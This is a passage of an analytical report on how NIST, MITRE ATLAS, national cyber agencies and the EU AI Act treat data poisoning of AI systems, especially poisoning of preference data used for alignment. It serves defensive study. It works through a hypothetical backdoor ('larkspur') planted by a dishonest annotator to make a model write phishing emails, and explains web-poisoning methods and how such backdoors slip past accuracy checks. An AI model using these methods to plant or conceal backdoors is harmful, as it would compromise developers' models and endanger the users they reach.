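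Both statements could be true of different systems. An attacker poisoning a bank's fraud detector probably has to get into the bank's own records, while a language-model developer collects text from the open web and preferences from people it hardly knows. Still, "control over the training process" seems too strict a condition, since the users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay simply sent it messages.

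### The 2020 interviews

The 2023 edition contained something close to a ranking. Vassilev and colleagues wrote that, according to a Microsoft report, industry considers poisoning "the most critical vulnerability of machine learning systems deployed in production". In the 2025 edition, they cite the same report only for the much milder claim that poisoning has gained more attention in industry.

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and none were start-ups. Ten worked in cybersecurity, and 22 were in fields that the researchers considered security-sensitive. Most were based in the United States or Europe.

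The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked, "Which attack would affect your org the most?" Respondents could choose only one.

| Attack | Answers |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing private data from a model) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data) | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (altering an input to fool a model) | 2 |
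| Five other attacks | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, but there were only 28 organisations, so either the table contains a mistake or one organisation chose twice. Poisoning came first with ten answers, though nearly two-thirds of the organisations chose something else. If two of those ten had gone to model stealing instead, the two attacks would have tied. But NIST counts backdoors as a kind of poisoning, and adding the four answers for backdoors would bring poisoning's total to 14, or half of the organisations.

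The question covered impact but not likelihood, so the answers could not show which attack is the greatest risk. Few respondents were well placed to judge impact, since only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst said such attacks looked "futuristic" next to phishing and ordinary malware. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay's fame may explain why respondents put poisoning first, and they quote a financial technology company that feared a similar attack on its product recommendations. They also write that organisations care most about attacks that could breach privacy, which is hard to reconcile with that ranking.

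None of this comes close to supporting "most critical vulnerability", and the interviews took place years before most companies used large language models. But the result is easy to shorten, and *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) summarises it as showing that poisoning was the 28 organisations' largest concern. That paper's own survey of practitioners found that some poisoning does happen in practice.

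### The limits of defences

NIST said in a news item about the taxonomy that developers have "no foolproof defense" against attacks such as poisoning. The reasons differ by type of attack.

Several defences look for training examples that damage the model or stand out from the rest. One method measures the model's accuracy with and without each example, then discards any example that lowers it. This could stop someone from ruining a spam filter, but a "larkspur" pair would probably pass, because the accuracy test wouldn't include the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a large share of it. An attacker can therefore plant fewer examples, which weakens the attack but makes it less likely to be noticed.

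Researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers, and many of these defences assume that the trigger never changes. According to one result, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. Searching for unusual patterns isn't enough, because a large dataset contains many that nobody planted.

A few defences offer a mathematical guarantee. One splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. Suppose 101 models choose between two answers, and the vote is 60 to 41. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Nine poisoned examples could reduce the majority to 51 to 50, so an attacker would need at least ten, all in different parts, to reverse the result.

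This approach is hard to apply to large language models. A developer would have to train many models, each on a fraction of the data, and combining their long written answers is harder than counting votes for "spam" or "not spam". Vassilev and colleagues call the results for guaranteed defences encouraging, but list very large models among the remaining challenges.

NIST's practical advice for language models is more modest. Dataset publishers should supply cryptographic hashes, and developers should check them and try to filter out poisoned examples, although NIST concedes that finding these in a large body of text "may be very difficult". Hashes would not help against a dishonest annotator, whose choices are in the dataset before the publisher hashes it. Like OWASP, NIST recommends designing applications on the assumption that the model is untrustworthy.

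### Classifying without ranking

Vassilev and colleagues say they "deliberately" leave aside how organisations should make decisions in light of these attacks. The best argument for this is that the right ranking of attacks depends on the system. A developer that retrains its model on users' ratings lets thousands of strangers add to its alignment data, and could reasonably put poisoning first. A law firm that uses someone else's model to read incoming email has almost no control over how that model was trained, but anyone can send the firm a malicious email, so it should probably start with prompt injection.

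A single ranking of attacks would mislead some companies, because outsiders have more access to some companies' systems than to others'. With NIST's scheme, each company can work out what access an outsider has, rule out the attacks that require more, and concentrate on the rest. The ranking may also depend on its purpose. Weak defences against backdoors are a good reason to fund research on backdoors, but a company deciding what to fix this month might sensibly start with a problem it knows how to solve.

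For help assessing risks, NIST refers readers to separate risk profiles for generative AI, including its own AI 600-1. That profile lists twelve risks alphabetically and discusses data poisoning under information security, so it does not rank poisoning either.

The main objection is that readers will infer a ranking anyway from how much space each attack gets. In the part on predictive AI, poisoning gets about nine pages, slightly more than evasion (fooling a finished model with altered inputs) and about 50% more than privacy attacks. In the part on generative AI, supply-chain attacks, which include all the poisoning attacks, get about two pages, while the two sections on prompting attacks get about eleven. Readers who see only one part might therefore conclude that poisoning is the biggest danger or that it hardly matters, depending on which part they read.

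Neither conclusion would be justified. The page counts probably reflect how much research there is to describe, and the language-model section is short partly because its defences overlap with those for predictive AI. But the concern is reasonable, because a reader who saw "most critical vulnerability" in the 2023 edition could easily have taken it as NIST's own verdict.

Leaving out priorities also has a practical drawback. A small company with one security engineer has to choose which risks to address first, and if NIST doesn't suggest an order, the engineer will probably use OWASP's. NIST could help without publishing a universal ranking. It could work through a few typical systems, such as those of a model developer with paid annotators and a company that rents a finished model, and show how the order of risks differs between them.

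## MITRE ATLAS and its evidence grades

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, does not rank attacks either, but it grades how well documented each one is. MITRE ATLAS (2026), the July release, gives training-data poisoning the highest grade, "realized", which means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The grade is probably correct, but the incidents that seem to support it date from 2016 and 2020, and neither involves a modern language model.

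### How the catalogue works

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. Both separate an attacker's aims, called tactics, from the means of achieving them, called techniques. ATLAS has 16 tactics, starting with reconnaissance. Training Data Poisoning is technique AML.T0020. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS also contains 37 mitigations, which MITRE links to the techniques they might prevent, and nearly 70 case studies.

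MITRE breaks each case study into steps and links every step to a technique and a tactic. In one recent case, researchers from the security team Unit 42 searched for references to published models whose authors' account names had become available to register. They later uploaded a malicious model under one of those names. MITRE classifies the search under the tactic of reconnaissance and the upload under resource development, using the technique Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts.

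Describing the "larkspur" attack, in which a data vendor's annotator plants preference pairs that make a model write phishing emails, would take at least two ATLAS entries. One is AI Supply Chain Compromise, an initial access technique, which covers how the pairs reach the developer. Another is Training Data Poisoning, which covers how they change the model. MITRE lists this second technique under persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold, presumably because the behaviour can outlast the data that caused it.

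MITRE labels each case study as either an incident or an exercise. Of the first 62, 44 are exercises and 18 are incidents, so most of the catalogue describes what researchers and testers have done. Some labels are debatable. MITRE lists a security lapse at the facial-recognition company Clearview AI as an incident, although the people who got in were security researchers. The security company Trend Micro described its own submission, AML.CS0028, as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE lists it as an exercise. According to the summary, researchers found thousands of exposed software stores, most of which would have let an outsider alter the contents, including AI models. The exercise label seems right, because the summary describes no attacker and no altered training data.

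### The three maturity levels

MITRE began grading techniques in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique's maturity as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use" and sets out three levels:

| Level | MITRE's test | What would meet it for "larkspur" |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique works in a research or academic setting | A researcher trains a model on poisoned pairs and the trigger works |
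| Demonstrated | It works in a red-team exercise (an authorised attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system | Testers get the pairs past a developer's normal checks and the finished model responds to the trigger |
| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real incident | A developer discovers that an outsider planted such pairs |

MITRE's levels resemble the relevance grades in NIST's guide to risk assessment, but MITRE's highest level requires only that the attack has been used against someone, while NIST's highest grade requires that the organisation itself has seen it.

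MITRE has given mixed signals about whether to use the maturity levels to set priorities. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter on the ATLAS website that lets users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". However, in red-teaming guidance added to the catalogue in July 2026, MITRE advised testers to prioritise attacks by likelihood and severity. A maturity level measures neither, although a real incident is some evidence that an attack is likely.

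Others have turned the ATLAS catalogue into something like a ranking. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, gives AML.T0020 a "priority score" of 108 and the technique *Publish Poisoned Datasets* a score of 89. MITRE's data file has no such scores.

### How MITRE grades poisoning

Several techniques in the July 2026 release involve poisoned data or models:

| Technique | Identifier | Grade |
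|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning | AML.T0020 | Realized |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | AML.T0115 | Realized |
| – Datasets | AML.T0115.000 | Demonstrated |
| – Models | AML.T0115.001 | Realized |
| – AI Agent Tools | AML.T0115.002 | Realized |
| Manipulate AI Model | AML.T0018 | Realized |
| – Poison AI Model | AML.T0018.000 | Demonstrated |
| – Embed Malware | AML.T0018.002 | Realized |

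ATLAS lists retrieval poisoning separately, as AML.T0070. Its case studies of attacks through a poisoned document store, such as those on Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot, are exercises, which is the kind of evidence required for a "demonstrated" grade.

The broader techniques seem to take the highest grade among their sub-techniques. For example, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts is graded "realized", although its sub-technique for datasets is graded only "demonstrated". A reader who looked up only the parent technique could conclude that attackers have published poisoned datasets, when the evidence for real attacks concerns models and agent tools.

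MITRE also hasn't resolved an overlap between two entries. Its description of Poison AI Model includes "training the model on poisoned data", which sounds very much like AML.T0020, yet MITRE grades one as demonstrated and the other as realized. Poison AI Model may be meant for attackers who control the model, and AML.T0020 for attackers who control only the data. Even so, someone classifying the "larkspur" attack could reasonably pick either entry, and the grade would depend on which they picked.

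### The cases behind the "realized" grade

Judging by their descriptions, three of the first 62 case studies concern the poisoning of data that models learn from:

| Case study | Year | Type | System or data | Did it alter a modern language model's training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay Poisoning (AML.CS0009) | 2016 | Incident | A Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations | No; Tay predates these models |
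| VirusTotal Poisoning (AML.CS0002) | 2020 | Incident | Malware samples on a sharing platform | No |
| Web-Scale Data Poisoning: Split-View Attack (AML.CS0025) | 2024 | Exercise | Ten large datasets collected from the web | No; researchers showed that an attacker could buy enough of the listed domains |

Only the two incidents could justify the grade, and Tay is much the stronger evidence. MITRE describes a coordinated attack on Tay by users of the message board 4chan, and says the system could be directly influenced by its conversations. The VirusTotal case involves a burst of altered ransomware samples from an unknown source. Security companies may train malware detectors on such samples, but in its summary MITRE does not identify a model that learned from these ones or behaved differently afterwards.

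Several other case studies resemble training-data poisoning but involve different attacks. In PoisonGPT, an exercise from 2023, researchers altered an open language model's weights, not its training data, to make it repeat a false fact, then uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The malicious models in a 2025 incident on the same site contained ordinary malware. In another exercise, a researcher planted false facts in ChatGPT's memory without changing the model.

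None of the three cases involves alignment data in the usual sense. Tay is the closest because it learned from its users after release. With modern models, user ratings are collected, filtered and used in a separate training run to produce a new version. Tay's attackers did not have to get through those steps.

Both incidents have been in the catalogue almost from the start. *Case Studies Page*, a list of eleven cases from ATLAS's predecessor, already includes them. By mid-2026 MITRE had added dozens more case studies, including incidents involving stolen cloud accounts, malicious agent tools and malware that queries a language model. The descriptions of the first 62 case studies include no newer real attack on training data.

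This may mean that such attacks are rare, that nobody notices them, or that the people who notice them don't contribute to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for the latest phase of work. Many are banks and security companies, which are well placed to see fraud and malware but would seldom have access to the preference data of a major language model. Microsoft is an obvious exception.

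### A wider definition with the same grade

MITRE rewrote the entry for AML.T0020 on 31 July 2026. The *Poison Training Data* page in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, still has the earlier wording. It describes an attacker who modifies data or labels to embed a vulnerability, which a backdoor trigger later activates. That description doesn't fit the chatbot Tay, which became abusive towards users generally and needed no trigger.

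The new description fits Tay better. It covers biased or unsafe behaviour and worse performance as well as backdoors, and it includes attackers who alter annotations or "manipulate feedback and data-collection processes". An annotator who submits dishonest rankings clearly falls within it, which makes it more useful for alignment data than OWASP's 2025 entry.

MITRE graded AML.T0020 as realized before it extended the definition to cover manipulation of the feedback used to align language models, and it kept the grade afterward. PromptRiskDB's copy of the earlier wording already shows the grade, so MITRE did not base it on an attack of that kind.

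### What the grade leaves out

The grade for AML.T0020 covers predictive, generative and agentic AI together. If MITRE split the technique by the data that an attacker poisons, the same case studies would probably lead to different grades:

| Narrower technique | Best case in ATLAS | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a chatbot that learns from live conversations | Tay | Realized |
| Poisoning malware samples used to train detectors | VirusTotal | Realized, if a detector learned from them |
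| Poisoning web data used for pre-training | Split-view exercise | Demonstrated |
| Poisoning preference data | None | Feasible, if published experiments support it |

A security manager at a language-model developer would learn much more from the last two rows than from the single grade that MITRE publishes.

The grade also doesn't reflect how often attacks happen, since one real attack is enough for "realized". MITRE's definition doesn't say that a grade expires, so a 2016 attack on a chatbot can support it indefinitely, even if no current system learns in the same way.

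The grades also leave out severity. Establish Accounts, a technique that can be as simple as signing up for an online service, has the same grade as training-data poisoning. That is reasonable as a record of whether attackers use each technique, but not as a measure of harm.

Low grades can be just as misleading. MITRE grades searching journals and conference proceedings for information about a target as only "feasible", though anyone can read a published paper. It gives the same grade to sending an AI service large numbers of queries to run up its owner's bill, which isn't hard either. This is probably because the catalogue has no case study of an attacker doing these things, so a low grade may mean only that nobody has documented an attack.

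If MITRE split the technique, a user who filtered the website for realized threats would no longer see attacks that poison preference data. The single grade overstates the evidence for attacks on alignment data, but it keeps them in those filtered results.

### Mitigations for AML.T0020

MITRE links seven mitigations to training-data poisoning. Most would do little to stop the dishonest annotator in the "larkspur" example, who has permission to submit data:

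| Mitigation | Identifier | Likely effect on the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Limit Model Artifact Release: publish less about production data and models | AML.M0001 | Little, because the annotator doesn't need published data |
| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest | AML.M0005 | Stops changes to other people's rankings, but not dishonest new ones |
| Sanitize Training Data: find and remove poisoned examples | AML.M0007 | Helps if reviewers recheck enough pairs |
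| Validate AI Model: test for triggers and watch for drift | AML.M0008 | Weak if nobody knows the trigger |
| AI Bill of Materials: list everything used to build the system | AML.M0023 | Identifies the vendor's dataset after a problem comes to light |
| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance: record sources and changes | AML.M0025 | Identifies the annotator's other pairs, if the record names individuals |
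| AI Red Team: carry out authorised attacks | AML.M0035 | Shows whether the developer's checks would catch such pairs |

The last is the most promising, and MITRE added it only in July 2026. MITRE advises testers to put controlled poisoned records or triggers into representative data pipelines, then see whether review, cleaning and model testing catch them. For preference data, a developer could plant 250 "larkspur" pairs in a test batch of 50,000. If reviewers recheck a random 1% of the batch, they will see two or three planted pairs on average, with roughly an 8% chance of seeing none. A reviewer who sees them might still correct each one as an ordinary mistake and never notice the repeated word. The exercise would directly measure whether reviewers recognise the planted pairs, which a written policy on data quality would not do.

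MITRE also lists alignment as a mitigation, under Generative AI Model Alignment (AML.M0022). It recommends methods such as reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and links the entry to nine attack techniques, including prompt injection and jailbreaks. MITRE warns in the entry that later fine-tuning can remove a model's alignment, but doesn't mention that an attacker could poison the feedback, which the revised AML.T0020 covers. NIST corrected a similar omission in its 2025 taxonomy, and MITRE could easily fix this one by cross-referencing the two ATLAS entries.

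### The case for grading evidence

The main advantage of MITRE's method is that its evidence is public, so outsiders can check the grade and find its flaws fairly easily. A reader who doubts that poisoning is "realized" can open the case studies, see that Tay is the main support, and decide how relevant it is. Readers have no comparable way to check OWASP's fifth place, which rests mainly on a vote.

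A grade also doesn't depend on other attacks, and should change only if the evidence or the definition does. The rise of excessive agency pushed poisoning down OWASP's list, but a surge in attacks on agents wouldn't change AML.T0020's grade.

Grading poisoning requires much less information than ranking it by expected loss, which would take figures on frequency and cost that nobody has. MITRE only has to establish where an attack has worked. Each company can then add its own estimates of likelihood and harm, as it would with NIST's taxonomy.

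These are good reasons to grade evidence, but weaker reasons to use the grades to set priorities. Tay is in the catalogue because it failed in public within a day. A successful "larkspur" backdoor could be in use for years before MITRE had an incident to record, if it ever did. A company that dealt with realized threats first would tend to favour attacks that victims notice and leave the well-hidden ones until last.

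## Advice and requirements from national agencies and lawmakers

National cybersecurity agencies tell organisations how to guard against poisoning, but rarely say how likely it is. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the most detailed advice, *AI Data Security* (2025), with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They released it on 22 May 2025, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Much of the advice is useful only to people who train models or assemble datasets, but most of those readers use AI systems that someone else trained.

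The agencies cover three areas of risk: the data supply chain (data that an organisation gets from others), maliciously modified data, and data drift. Drift occurs when a system's inputs gradually diverge from its training data, with no attacker involved. Poisoning comes up in all three areas, including drift, because operators have to tell the two apart.

### Poisoning a web dataset

The agencies explain two attacks on web data that OWASP's 2025 entry only mentions. One of them, split-view poisoning, works on datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. Suppose a curator checks a page and lists it in 2022, and its owner lets the domain name expire in 2024. An attacker can then buy the name and put new content at the old address. A developer who downloads the dataset in 2025 gets the attacker's content. According to the NSA and its partners, an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset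 to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. Those prices come from an experiment by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues.

Frontrunning poisoning is possible on Wikipedia because the site publishes a copy of its pages twice a month at known times. A well-timed false edit stays in the published copy even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

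To counter split-view poisoning, the curator publishes a hash of each page and the developer discards any page that no longer matches its hash. This also discards pages with harmless changes, because correcting a single typo changes the hash. Wikipedia could counter frontrunning by copying its pages in a random order, or by freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. The agencies admit that a reviewer may miss an edit that looks valid to a person but affects what a model learns.

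Neither defence suits data that a developer crawls from the open web, where no curator has recorded what each page should contain. For this data, the agencies suggest trusting only material that appears on many separate sites. That may work for captions on popular pictures, but most articles and forum posts appear on only one site. The agencies also advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now.

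The agencies rarely compare risks, but they do judge web-crawled data riskier than curated data because fewer people check it. A developer can use this comparison to decide which data to inspect first, but not whether to spend money on defending against poisoning or on something else.

### The recommended controls

The NSA and its partners recommend ten general practices:

- use reliable sources and record where data came from
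- verify data with hashes
- sign datasets and revisions digitally
- process data on trusted infrastructure
- classify data and control access to it
- encrypt it
- store it securely
- use privacy-preserving techniques
- delete it securely
- keep reassessing the risks

About half of these measures mainly keep data secret. Encryption and secure deletion, for instance, do little about data that was already poisoned when it arrived. Provenance records, hashes and signatures are more relevant to poisoning. The agencies want organisations to keep provenance in a signed, append-only log so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed.

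The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) states in its guidance on AI supply chains that hashes and signatures show that a file matches what its publisher released, but not that the publisher's version was clean.

The advice on telling poisoning from drift is weaker. The NSA and its partners say that slow changes in a system's performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. This rule would have detected the attack on Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within a day. It would miss the "larkspur" backdoor, which makes a model write phishing emails when a prompt contains that word, because performance on ordinary prompts wouldn't change. A patient attacker could also avoid abrupt changes by submitting five poisoned pairs a week, which would add up to 250 in under a year.

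Guidance from 2026 adds to these controls without changing the approach. In March, the Australian Signals Directorate reissued its supply-chain guidance with agencies from seven other countries. The directorate's change log, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new advice, including to quarantine outside data until someone has tested it and to test whether models behave as expected. The agencies also warn that such a test is worthless if an attacker has poisoned the reference data. *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, the French agency ANSSI's list of publications, includes a joint document from May 2026 on software bills of materials for AI, which are inventories of a system's components. The Australian-led guidance tells organisations to require these inventories from suppliers.

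### The evidence that the agencies cite

The NSA and its partners cite 2023 investigations by "various industry professionals" to support the claim that poisoning web data is practical, but their reference is to a single paper, by Carlini and colleagues. OWASP's 2025 entry also lists this research among its references, and MITRE ATLAS bases its split-view exercise on it. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a 2023 blog post by Martin R for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), relies on it too. Someone who read all four might wrongly conclude that four organisations had independently found the attack to be practical.

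That doesn't make the paper wrong, and one good demonstration is enough to show that an attack can work. The agencies' conclusion is also suitably modest. They call the two attacks "viable threats" for anyone using web-scale data and report no case of an attacker carrying out either one.

In a case study in later guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate goes further and says joint reporting has confirmed that attackers are "already poisoning" training data. The copy of the guidance on the New Zealand agency's site, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, links from the same page to the May 2025 publication. The closest sentence in that publication is that malicious actors "employ data poisoning to corrupt the learning process". In context, this explains the purpose of poisoning, and the agencies don't cite an incident to support it. Unless the Australian agency has other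 evidence that it doesn't mention, it has presented a general description as a confirmed fact.

In its case study, the first version of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) also reported that research had found around 25% of organisations to be victims of data poisoning. In March 2026 the agency changed this to "several organisations" without listing the edit in the change log. It also replaced two percentages about data leaks with vaguer wording, so it may have been removing survey figures generally rather than doubting the one about poisoning.

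The agency didn't name its source, but it was probably *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025). The compliance-software company IO commissioned the underlying survey of 3,001 information security workers in Britain and the United States. In the survey, 26% said their business had experienced AI data poisoning in the past year, compared with 19% for ransomware. It is hard to believe that an attack victims struggle to notice affected more businesses than one that locks their files for ransom. The phrase "several organisations" is much safer than the 26% figure, but it gives a security manager almost nothing to plan with.

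### Earlier joint guidance

Two earlier sets of joint guidance also mention poisoning. The 2023 guidelines for secure AI system development, which Britain led and the Australian Cyber Security Centre republished, are for organisations that provide AI systems. The agencies list prompt injection and data poisoning, in that order, as examples of attacks, but don't compare them.

The guidelines are more useful on who should act. The agencies argue that users usually can't see enough of a system to judge its risks, so the provider should take responsibility for security. If the provider can't remove a risk, it should tell customers that they are accepting it. This makes sense for poisoning, because a company that rents a finished model can't inspect the training data. The May 2025 advice moves some responsibility back to users by asking them to seek assurances from the model's developer, and to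 be cautious if they don't get them. A government department might get such assurances from a large AI company, but a small business probably couldn't. In any case, the developer would only be certifying that it knew of no compromised data.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2024) led the writing of *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, working with agencies from ten other countries. The guidance is for organisations that use AI, and poisoning is the first threat it describes. Its example is Tay, which also supports MITRE's "realized" grade.

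The order doesn't seem to be a ranking. In the current version, the Australian Signals Directorate introduces the list as "some common AI related threats" and doesn't number them or explain the order. Input manipulation, including prompt injection, comes second, followed by hallucinations (confident false statements), privacy and intellectual property problems, and model stealing. A ranking by frequency would surely have put hallucinations first. The order seems to follow a model's life, from training to use. Still, a reader could easily take the first threat on a list from eleven governments to be the most serious.

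### Where agencies come closest to a rating

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has made the clearest judgement about likelihood. In a press release for the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, ANSSI wrote that classic cyberattacks remained the most credible scenarios against AI systems. It argued that these systems have the same weaknesses as other software, such as user accounts that attackers can take over and flaws in built-in components. It listed poisoning as one of three kinds of attack specific to AI.

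ANSSI in effect ranks ordinary attacks above AI-specific ones, so a company with weak passwords on its data store should fix those before it buys a tool that scans for poisoned examples. The two categories overlap, because an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can use it to alter training data. ANSSI gave no figures, and its judgement covers all kinds of AI systems, not only those that use language models.

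A year later, CERT-FR, France's incident response centre, published *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a twelve-page summary of threats seen in 2025. Its part on attacks against AI systems starts with the poisoning of models to alter data or spread disinformation. Including the subject in such a short summary shows that the centre thought it worth covering, but its position is not a rating, as was also true of the Australian list.

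Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has addressed the attacks in separate publications. Its *Generative AI Models* (2025) is a general survey of opportunities and risks for companies and public authorities. In November 2025, it also issued practical countermeasures to evasion attacks on language models. *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) describes these attacks as malicious inputs that get around a model's safeguards. The publication of a guide to evasion suggests that developers need help with it, but does not imply that evasion is more likely or more harmful than poisoning.

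The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, took an approach closer to NIST's in its 2021 report *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*. The report treated poisoning as one of several classes of threat and matched these classes with security controls.

British officials have come closest to putting prompt injection ahead of poisoning. In his 2023 post, Martin R wrote that people had published hundreds of examples of prompt injection, while for poisoning he cited research showing that it was feasible. This difference in evidence resembles the gap between MITRE's grades, but one would expect it even if the two attacks were equally dangerous, since anyone with a chatbot can try prompt injection in a minute. Martin R called both attacks extremely difficult to detect and mitigate.

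UK government guidance on prompt risks lists data poisoning among attack methods, then describes two "particularly popular" attacks, the first of which is prompt injection. An attack's popularity is some evidence of how likely it is, but not of how much harm it would do.

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the strongest British warning in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He argues that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. He fears a wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications. His post doesn't discuss poisoning, so it isn't evidence that poisoning matters less. He also cites OWASP's ranking of prompt injection in first place, and the security practitioners who vote on that list probably read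 NCSC posts, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than it looks.

The Australian-led agencies don't rank the risks themselves, and they let each organisation decide which measures to prioritise. For advice specific to language models, they refer readers to OWASP's Top 10, so a reader who follows their guidance will end up with OWASP's order.

### What the law requires

Among these documents, the EU's AI Act is one of the few that create duties, and its Article 15 names data poisoning. Providers of high-risk AI systems must make them resilient to outsiders' attempts to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Lawmakers listed data poisoning first but gave it no extra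 weight. A provider that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which are mainly those used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, or as safety components in regulated products. A general chatbot isn't normally one of them. If a company builds a tool for screening job applications on a language model that it rents, the company is the provider of the high-risk system and has to deal with poisoning "where appropriate". But it can't see the preference data used to train the model, so it can do little more than test the finished tool and ask the model's developer for assurances.

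If the underlying model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer has separate duties to carry out adversarial testing and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Those provisions have applied since August 2025 and don't mention data poisoning. The explicit duty to address poisoning therefore falls on the company building on the model, which has less control over the training data.

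As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act applies Article 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in products already covered by EU safety law a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers may therefore need to check the current timetable before relying on the original text.

The British government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April. Both contain thirteen principles and divide the work among developers, system operators (organisations that run an AI system) and data custodians (those who control the data). The government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* cites the 2023 joint guidelines and the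 NCSC's machine learning principles, so the code draws on advice the agencies had already given.

The code is more specific about poisoning than the AI Act. Under the code, developers and operators should include data poisoning in their threat modelling, and operators should check their logs for signs of it. Developers who use public data should record at least where each item came from and when they obtained it. The code's reason is that a developer will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

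Dated records of collected data help developers find out whether a poisoning attack affected them, though they don't prevent the attack. If researchers announced that a hijacked website had served poisoned pages for one week in March, a developer with these records could check within hours whether it had collected anything from the site that week, but might never find out without them.

### Alignment data in the guidance and the law

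Several of these documents mention alignment data, but none has a separate set of controls for it. The NSA and its partners address it most directly. They tell organisations to authenticate data used for fine-tuning, "alignment" and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and to have whoever revises a dataset sign the change. They also want user feedback to meet the same security standards as other training data.

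If annotators signed each ranking, the developer would have a reliable record of who ranked which pair. The signatures wouldn't reveal an attack, because a dishonest annotator can sign a dishonest ranking.

In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies tell providers to document the sources of fine-tuning data and of human feedback, and to check user feedback before training on it. The British code includes similar advice. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* warns that incorrect feedback could manipulate a model. The AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, a definition broad enough to include preference pairs.

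NCSC's *Machine learning principles* do not specifically cover reinforcement learning, and the agency expects that developers who use it will need additional security measures. The principles could still apply to the reward model, which is trained on human rankings in the ordinary way. They don't cover the later step, in which the language model learns to score highly with the reward model, so they don't address, for example, an attacker who tampers with the program that issues rewards.

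The Australian Signals Directorate's supply-chain guidance links data poisoning to five codes in NIST's taxonomy. All five concern a model's availability or integrity, and none covers misuse, the category for getting round a model's refusals. The guidance does mention malicious responses to "a specific data feature", which fairly describes a trigger, but a reader might not realise that poisoned preference data can remove safety behaviour.

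The agencies' advice to require that a web-crawled caption appear on many sites could be adapted to fill part of this gap. A developer could require several people to agree on each ranking. Suppose a vendor has 100 annotators, assigns three at random to each of 50,000 pairs, and accepts the majority's choice. Two honest annotators who agreed would outvote a lone attacker. Two attackers working together would be assigned the same pair only about 30 times, and they would want to poison few of those pairs. The main drawback is that the developer would pay for three times as many rankings.

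### The case for advice without a ranking

The best argument for the agencies' approach is that some defences only work if an organisation adopts them before an attack. If nobody records which annotator ranked which pair of responses, a developer can't reconstruct it two years later. Removing poison from a trained model is also much harder than keeping it out. If an agency waited for a major incident before giving advice, the advice would come too late for every model already in use.

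SQL injection, an attack on databases, is an example of the harm that delay can cause. According to David C, researchers first described it in the 1990s and attacks peaked around 2010. Developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of compromises and data leaks.

Some of the controls also take little computation. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for one large model, which is 44 terabytes of text at about four bytes a token. A single processor core that hashes 500 megabytes a second could hash that much text in about a day, which is almost no computation compared with training the model.

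Many controls are useful even if nobody ever attempts poisoning, so an organisation doesn't need a precise estimate of how likely poisoning is before adopting them. Hashes reveal accidental corruption as well as tampering. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends multi-factor authentication and limits on privileged accounts because they protect against both data poisoning and model theft. Backups let a company restore clean data after poisoning and are also a standard defence against ransomware.

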